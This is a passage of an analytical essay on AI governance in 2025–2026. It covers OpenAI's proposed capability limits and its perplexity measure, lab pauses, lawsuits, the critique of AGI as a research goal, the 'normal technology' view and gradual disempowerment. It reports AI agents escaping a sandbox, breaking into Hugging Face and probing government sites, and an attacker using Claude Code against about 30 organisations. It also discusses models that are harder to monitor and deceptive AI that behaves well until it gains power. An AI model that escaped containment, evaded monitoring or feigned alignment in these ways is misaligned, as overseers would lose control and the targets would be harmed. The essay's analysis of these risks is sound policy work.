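The proposal leaves most of the practical questions open. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. It also has no start date, because it depends on an agreement that the labs haven't made. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the proposal, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is too harsh a reading of the principles, which would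 stop a lab that couldn't show its safeguards worked, but it is about right as a description of what constrained OpenAI on the day of publication.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

To measure progress towards the limits, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If the pieces that really came next had been given the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_N$, then

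$$\text{perplexity} = \frac{1}{\sqrt[N]{p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N}}$$

A model that gave two successive pieces probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, because the square root of 1/16 is 1/4. Its average uncertainty was the same as in a guess among four equally likely options. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence. He published OpenAI's perplexity scores, although they would show competitors where the company stood. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the scores for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the logarithm of perplexity fell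 by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year.

This is useful evidence of a sudden acceleration. Perplexity also reflects better training methods, unlike the limit on computing power in the Microsoft contract. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. The article also quotes a commentator who makes the same comparison with computing power but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing.

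This measure would need work before rival labs could share it. OpenAI tested its models on its own private code. Other labs can't take that test unless OpenAI hands over the code, which they could then train on. The score also depends on how a model divides up text. One model might treat a word as a single piece and give it a probability of 1/16, for a perplexity of 16. Another might split the word in two and give each half 1/4, for a perplexity of 4, even though the probability of the whole word is still 1/16. An independent body could solve both problems by keeping a secret test and calculating scores per character.

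A harder problem is that perplexity describes the base model, before the training and software that turn it into an agent. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when OpenAI's software preserved its reasoning, but its perplexity stayed the same because the underlying model hadn't changed. A lab close to the limit could keep improving the later training and software without changing the base model.

### Limits relative to people

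Perplexity doesn't compare machines with people, so someone has to decide which score counts as too far beyond human ability. This seems to raise the same problem as human-level thresholds, because AI's abilities are uneven.

OpenAI partly answers this by saying that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Researchers could test this by hiding 100 harmful steps in records of each model's work. If reviewers found 95 of them with the current model but only 60 with the next, people would be losing the ability to monitor models, whether or not anyone would call the next one superintelligent. Reviewers might do well with essays and badly with chip designs, but a limit could use the worst result.

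So a limit based on monitoring is better than one based on matching people in general. It could also apply immediately. The UK AI Security Institute was already finding newer models harder to monitor, so a lab that took the principle seriously might already have reached the first limit.

The effect of limiting AI relative to what people can do depends on whether "people" includes people using AI. Suppose an unaided person scores 100 on some measure, and AI may score no more than twice as much as people can. The first limit is 200. If people working with a 200-point AI can score 150, the limit rises to 300. If they can score 200 with a 300-point AI, it rises to 400, and so on without end. Altman and Brockman want human abilities to grow alongside AI, which is an attractive aim, but a limit that rises because of the technology it restricts won't hold that technology back for long. The limit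 would have to be based on what people can understand and check without relying on the model in question.

### Costly acts and cheap requests

The labs' sacrifices are the strongest evidence that they mean what they say. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its latest models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for training and testing. It was the second pause in three months. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security improvements made after the attack on Hugging Face were insufficient. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI pauses frontier model training again") adds that the pause also covered evaluations and some internal use of the models, and that OpenAI would not restart the training run involved. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for businesses kept running. OpenAI later said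 it had paused "at a real competitive cost", which is plausible, though it published no figure.

OpenAI itself decided when to begin the same pause, what counted as an adequate safeguard and whether it was confident enough to resume. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Not For Private Gain makes a similar point about the earlier incident, in which employees chose how to supervise an untested model and how soon to resume work after a partial fix. A company can make such decisions well, but outsiders have to trust that it did.

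Both labs have asked for outside rules. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI wanted an international body able to slow AI development. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation with compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how far AI can speed up its own development, and measures to pace frontier development.

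It isn't hypocritical for a lab to ask for a rule that it wouldn't follow alone. Suppose slowing down for a year would cost a lab $10 billion if its rivals carried on, but $1 billion if every lab slowed down, and the lab values the extra safety at $3 billion. The lab should support a rule that binds everyone but refuse to slow down by itself.

Lab leaders also risk little by asking for limits they are unlikely to get. Donald Trump said that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. The New York legislator Alex Bores, quoted by Curi and colleagues, warned that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Amodei's commitment to embedded evaluators is better evidence of sincerity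 than his appeals to Congress, because Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators without waiting for a law.

Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, suspects that the companies that would profit from AGI have a different motive for requesting safety rules, which is to make it harder for new firms to compete. Whether a rule would have that effect depends on what it requires. A $50 million audit is trivial for a company with revenue of $50 billion and ruinous for one with revenue of $100 million. A cap on capability has the opposite effect, since the leading lab reaches it first and everyone else can catch up. OpenAI's first principle would therefore hurt OpenAI more than a small rival, while its second would favour companies that can afford to demonstrate their safeguards.

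### Who writes the terms

The 2026 texts don't fit Barkett's four moves as neatly as the 2024 essays did. Risk now affects their recommendations, so it passes Barkett's test of having some effect on the argument. The claim of inevitability has weakened at OpenAI, though Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". But the claim to be indispensable has grown stronger. Amodei writes openly that a careful company can make AI safer than it would be without that company, and that its example is most effective if it is in the lead.

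The labs also wrote the first drafts. OpenAI proposed the principles, chose the measure and supplied the first scores, and Amodei outlined a law that would govern his own company. The labs know the technology best, so it would be foolish to ignore their drafts, but whoever writes the first draft decides what others argue about. People who debate the right perplexity score have already accepted that labs will keep building more capable models until they reach it.

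Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed people, but not how society should decide. Barkett would like public forums where companies have to appear as businesses with their own interests and people treat the path to AGI as a series of choices. Barkett leaves the design of these forums to others. Two events in November 2026 gave some idea of what such forums might look like.

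On the day OpenAI published its proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Unlike OpenAI's proposal, Burnham's comes from someone voters can remove and has at least a rough timetable. In the 2024 essays, people in poorer countries appear mainly as future beneficiaries, but the G20 includes India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, whose governments would help write the compact.

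The Compact, however, is no more specific about limits than OpenAI is, and its slogan is nearly the same as OpenAI's. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain would also need agreement from an American president who has ruled out slowing down. Barkett might see the similar language as a sign that governments have adopted the labs' picture of the future, but the prime minister and the chief executive could equally have noticed the same danger.

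On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

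This comes close to the forum Barkett wants, because the law in question treats the labs as businesses. The labs would contradict their leaders if they told the court that the danger is small, but if they said it is large, they would have to explain why it is fair to impose it on everyone else. Amodei's essays suggest they could reply that the danger depends on how people build AI, and that less careful developers would carry on if Anthropic stopped. An order from a Californian court might even prove the second point, since it would do little to restrain a lab in China.

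Whatever the court decides, the case could discourage executives from warning the public about AI. If public warnings become evidence against the companies that give them, lawyers will advise executives to stop. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, already thought that executives were franker about their fears in private. The Manchester Compact might lead to a legal duty to disclose risks and incidents, which would make silence less attractive.

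## Two proposals to organise AI research and safety without AGI

In 2025, before OpenAI proposed its limits, two groups of critics suggested other ways to organise the field. Sixteen researchers asked their colleagues to stop treating AGI as the goal of AI research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that society should handle AI much as it handled electricity and the internet.

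### Six traps

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six "traps" that stop researchers from choosing good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse. The paper was presented at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote it, had also helped write the reply to the pause letter.

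The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use one word for different goals. Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman both announced AGI in 2026 without defining it, so a listener could easily have thought they agreed about what had happened. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to disagreement itself. Fairness researchers know that mathematical definitions of fairness conflict. For example, a bank can approve the same share of loan applicants from two groups, or treat applicants who are equally likely to repay the same way, but it often can't do both. Fairness researchers therefore have to say which definition they mean, which people who talk about AGI often don't do.

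"Supercharging bad science" refers to vague concepts that make claims hard to test. One team, for example, built a model that could connect the objects in a picture with their wider setting, and took this as evidence of "imagination". The result may be real, but it doesn't show that the model has what people usually mean by the word.

"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice about what matters as purely technical. The paper's example is Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence, which looks neutral but depends on somebody's choice of weights.

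In a "goal lottery", luck or money leads people to adopt a goal with too little merit. Researchers neglected deep learning for decades while companies invested heavily in expert systems, which follow hand-written rules. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because the available chips happened to suit it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think OpenAI's definition of AGI won a similar lottery, since "economically valuable work" is what investors pay for. But AGI was itself unfashionable in the 1990s, and its supporters could have complained then that the lottery favoured narrow programs.

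"Generality debt" builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to avoid deciding what it is for. The name comes from technical debt, the extra work that programmers leave for later when they take shortcuts. If a hospital buys a general model before deciding whether it will summarise notes or suggest doses, somebody still has to test it for each use, which is harder once doctors depend on it.

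The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is leaving out people who could improve the goals, including the communities that AI affects, experts in other fields and researchers without huge computing budgets. The paper cites image recognition software that labelled Black people as gorillas, a problem that persisted more than eight years after people identified it.

That example also shows a weakness in the evidence. The image software was a narrow product, and researchers were pursuing benchmark scores long before AGI became a popular goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that AGI makes such problems worse, and they don't measure by how much. They are most convincing about generality debt, because people who want to build a system that can do everything have little reason to specify its uses.

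They recommend stating goals specifically, pursuing many goals in many ways, and letting more people help choose them. A lab that followed this advice might replace "progress towards AGI" with "find 10% more breast cancers without more false alarms". It would divide its computing power among several methods and ask radiologists and patients whether it had picked the right target. The preference for variety resembles the "digital plurality" in *How AI Fails Us*.

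Some researchers have tried to define AGI better by proposing levels, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, with particular risks attached to each. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that such work might avoid the traps, but they still object to AGI as a goal. They don't think the field should unite behind one vision, and people usually adopt AGI as a goal to make it do so. If the field must have a single vision, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is close to OpenAI's promise with AGI removed and is just as hard to interpret, though they would leave the interpretation to democratic processes rather than a company.

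They also accept that a strong consensus may be crucial in an emergency such as climate change. People who expect AI to cause extinction think they face such an emergency, but they can agree on preventing a disaster without making AGI the goal of research.

### What AI researchers said they wanted

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77% of respondents prioritised designing systems "with an acceptable risk-benefit profile", while 23% prioritised "the direct pursuit of AGI". About three quarters also thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

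The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. Not all of them answered every question. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example. If a similar share answered those on AGI, the 77% would be about 200 people.

The poll is good evidence that AGI wasn't the field's agreed priority in early 2025, but it doesn't show that 77% of respondents wanted to abandon it. Hardly anyone opposes an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and a researcher at a frontier lab could sincerely choose that option while working on AGI.

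### Invention, application and diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor focus less on what researchers aim for than on what happens after they succeed. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control and that will change society through the same slow process as earlier tools. They also count electricity as normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

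That process begins with invention, which produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation then turns the method into products. Adoption follows when people start using the products, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations, habits and laws adjust. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little from it until they had redesigned their factories around production lines. Generative AI looked similar in August 2024, when 40% of American adults were using it but it was used in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

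AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting the disease from the treatment. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, and they would still need to be cautious with a better language model.

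In May 2025 the two authors applied this reasoning to AGI in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion proved beyond doubt that it worked and had immediate effects. They argue that a declaration of AGI would neither settle whether a system qualifies nor have immediate effects. No laboratory test can establish that a system outperforms medical researchers, for example, because that depends partly on whether society allows the system to run large experiments on people. If AGI means a system that transforms the economy, people can recognise it only in retrospect.

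### Control without superhuman overseers

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves problems, from power, which is how much it can change in the world. They expect capability to keep increasing, so they would prevent a loss of control by limiting power.

A bank that uses a model to process refunds could give it access only to the accounts it needs, stop it automatically if it pays out more than $10,000 in an hour, make every payment reversible for a day, and have auditors check a sample. The auditors needn't be smarter than the model or understand how it works. Engineers already use all these methods on other systems. Narayanan and Kapoor have less confidence in human approval of every action, because either the reviewers approve actions without properly checking them or the company loses business to competitors that skip the step.

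The scheme would fail if the model could persuade the auditors not to check. The two authors predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. If they are wrong about persuasion, control becomes much harder.

They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the major risks, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements ruled out an impact. But a speculative risk can still be urgent, as this one would have been if the asteroid had been due the following month.

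Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic mainly because organisations test systems on small jobs before trusting them with large ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, people would soon stop using it. This is a good answer to fears about machines that take orders too literally, but a poor one to fears about a machine that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor call that kind of deception an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it, but the UK AI Security Institute's finding that newer models are harder to monitor suggests that detection methods are falling behind.

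### One cyberattack, two responses

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed China sponsored had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used it to attack about 30 organisations, including financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, reports Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work.

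Someone who accepts the AGI framing would focus first on the model. If AI can already carry out most of an attack, a later model may carry out all of it, perhaps without anyone asking it to. The natural policy is nonproliferation, or limiting who can get the most capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, so they would look first at the 30 targets.

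| Where to act | AGI framing | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test for dangerous abilities and hold back a model that fails | Give defenders time and tools to fix weaknesses |
| Access to models | License developers, restrict open-weight models and chip exports | Keep powerful models widely available, including to defenders |
| The attacker's request | Train the model to refuse | Expect some harmful requests to look innocent |
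| The target | A secondary concern | Patch software, filter email, limit each user's access, pay people who report flaws |
| An AI that attacks by itself | Solve alignment, or stop training | Use the same defences as against human attackers, and monitor the AI |

The two authors distrust refusals as a safeguard because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. An attacker might ask for a list of employees who post about their work, and then for a friendly email inviting one of them to a conference. Both requests could have come from a marketing department. But the argument is weaker for agents. Claude Code carried out whole sequences of steps, so it had more context than a model that writes a single email.

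They give further reasons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Countries could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and according to the essay, open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Better tools for finding software flaws have also helped defenders before. Fuzzers, which feed software strange inputs until something breaks, have been finding flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Although anyone can download them, they became mainly a defensive tool.

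Thompson accepted much of the broader theory, listing the bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and early "safety chaos" that normally come with a new technology. But he thought AI's dangers were abnormal because even its developers can't foresee them, and he thought governments might have to stop companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor call such measures extraordinary. These measures restrict people before any harm has occurred, put the burden on companies instead of the attackers, and often bypass normal lawmaking. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule them out, but they want a stronger justification.

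Delaying the release of dangerous models and strengthening defences against them can support each other. If 1,000 hospitals needed better defences and a programme could protect 100 a month, a lab that held back a dangerous model for six months would give the programme time to protect 600 of them before attackers got something similar. If the lab released the model immediately, the programme would have barely started when the attacks began, but a delay without the programme would protect hospitals only briefly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they consider voluntary tests a fairly mild intervention.

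The conflict is sharper over open-weight models. The two authors want them because such models spread power and help defenders, but nobody can withdraw a model after release if it turns out to be dangerous. They concede that promoting open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend promoting them cautiously while preparing to change course.

They also concede that the American federal government isn't good at the work resilience requires. Legislators would have to fund it, agencies would have to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies would have to act. A licensing rule needs the cooperation of far fewer organisations. A fair comparison would therefore set the resilience governments are likely to achieve against the restrictions they are likely to enforce, and both may be weak. Even so, Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon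 Requires Endurance*, a paper for the RAND research institute, that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

These arguments leave room for some AI regulation. According to Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor's case doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

### Dangers the proposals could miss

A list of specific goals or tests can overlook what a general system does by combining its abilities. A lab might test separately whether a model can find software flaws, write convincing emails and manage a long project, and judge each result tolerable. But a model that can do all three can run an attack like the one on the 30 organisations. Testers can add that combination once they think of it, but a general system has more combinations than anyone can list. Good defences at the target help, because a patched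 server is safer whatever combination the attacker uses, though they help less against a danger nobody has imagined.

Diffusion may also be fast where it matters most for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor exempt attackers from their argument about slow adoption, since a criminal doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. AI labs may be another exception. A lab can invent a method, build a tool with it and have its own programmers using the tool within weeks. By September 2026 Amodei was writing that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors.

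Narayanan and Kapoor think that even unlimited progress in the lab would run into limits outside it, such as the time needed to experiment on people and to reform institutions. This is a reasonable forecast about the economy, but it is less reassuring about safety, because they also claim that AI's risks come mainly from deployment. OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so customers had no chance to reject them as unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had given the agents too much power by running them in an environment they could escape from. That is probably right, but it means that controls have to be in place inside the lab before anyone adopts the product.

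Another problem with resilience is that it requires a chance to recover. Recovering from 99 accidents out of 100 is little comfort if the hundredth is an engineered pandemic that kills most people. For biology, Narayanan and Kapoor mostly recommend prevention, including screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials. These are nonproliferation measures applied to materials instead of models, and they make sense because a bioterrorist needs physical supplies. An AI that copied itself across the internet would need only computers, which are much harder to keep out of its reach.

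### The exchange with the authors of "AI 2027"

Two weeks before *AI as Normal Technology* came out, the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. The group later replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expected AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and thought the resulting systems would overcome the limits that their argument relies on.

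The two sides often misunderstood each other. Scott Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027", argued that nothing about evolution on the African savanna would have made people the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They said they had meant that trained teams with modern tools, including AI, were near the limit of forecasting ability, not that unaided brains were. They therefore expected better AI to improve these teams' forecasts too.

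They found more common ground in November 2025, in a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides expected AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and thought that its arrival within a decade "would not be normal at all". Three of the "AI 2027" authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer, because they thought developers would need a long period of real-world feedback.

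*AGI is not a milestone* uses a demanding version of AGI to mark the point where its own framework would fail. This is consistent because the paper holds that strong AGI depends on a system's surroundings as well as its design. Even so, the concept was useful for stating the disagreement exactly.

The groups also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, and both wanted to keep AI from controlling critical systems such as data centres and nuclear weapons. They supported independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and wanted governments to watch for rapid progress that a company was keeping secret. A government could adopt these policies without deciding which group was right about superintelligence.

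Their shared forecasts had a mixed record a year later. They said AI might still fail at mundane tasks in 2029, which fits Astra's poor results on ordinary office procedures. They thought AI might master existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and Astra came close on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 with OpenAI's own software. But they expected that AI wouldn't discover new science independently by early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, the Navier–Stokes proof from OpenAI's internal model contradicted that forecast more than two years before that date.

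Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't count the proof against their main thesis. They had written that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because their view is about how slowly effects follow capabilities. This is consistent, but it makes their view hard to refute with news about models. Better tests of it would be how fast companies change the way they work and how often AI causes serious accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor planned to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular industries. They also acknowledged that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

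Critics have also objected to the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the word doesn't fit a view in which machines could take over much of human work within a few decades. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who proposed the view, partly agree, and have said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had made their point clearly enough. *AI is not normal technology* criticises their reasoning, arguing that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. This is correct, since an epidemic also starts gradually. But the essay says their policies may still be right, because strong defences are even more important if the technology is abnormal.

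In their 2026 reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor kept their position but were more openly worried. They wrote that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, that schools, hospitals and power grids would be "at real risk", and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They warned that governments that failed to invest in resilience would later be forced into more burdensome and less effective measures. The essay is about people misusing AI, so it leaves open how they would respond to agents that attack on their own.

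### Losing control without a takeover

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, distinguishes "decisive" existential risk, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms from AI build up and weaken the structures that society depends on. For example, a country could recover from forged election videos alone or a cyberattack on its power grid alone, but if the videos destroy trust in the election and leave a weak government, that government might handle the cyberattack badly.

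Narayanan and Kapoor say their priorities roughly match the accumulative side of this distinction. But Kasirzadeh's account relies heavily on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, while they worry more about companies and governments using AI for ordinary purposes in ways that increase inequality and concentrate power. Unlike her, they also think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

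Some dangers involve neither an attacker nor a malfunction. A Lawfare article calls for a "structural" view of risk to cover these, including AI's effect on nuclear deterrence. If AI made missile submarines easy to find, a country might fear losing its weapons to a surprise attack and prepare to launch them sooner. That would make war more likely even if every system worked as intended.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of reasoning to a permanent loss of human influence. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight, vote and buy things. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that dependence weakens. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages has good reason to keep its people healthy and educated. If AI companies come to pay 80% of the taxes instead, that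 reason is much weaker, even if the country still holds elections. The companies can then use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the change.

This resembles Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap, except that Kulveit and colleagues fear the owners of the machines could lose influence too. An owner who insists on overruling a more capable AI may lose business to one who doesn't, so competition could push even owners out of decision-making.

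The outcome isn't inevitable. Norway has remained a democracy despite large oil revenues, probably partly because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Voters who see the danger early could tax AI companies, share out the income and reserve some decisions for people. But they would have to act while they still had influence, and each step towards losing it might look like a sensible way to save money.

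Kulveit and colleagues' argument also challenges one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main reasons for optimism. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep people in control because poorly supervised AI will make too many mistakes to be good for business. Companies would lose that incentive if AI stopped making those mistakes. If the bank's refund system became almost perfectly reliable, its auditors would find little, and the bank could save money by dismissing them.
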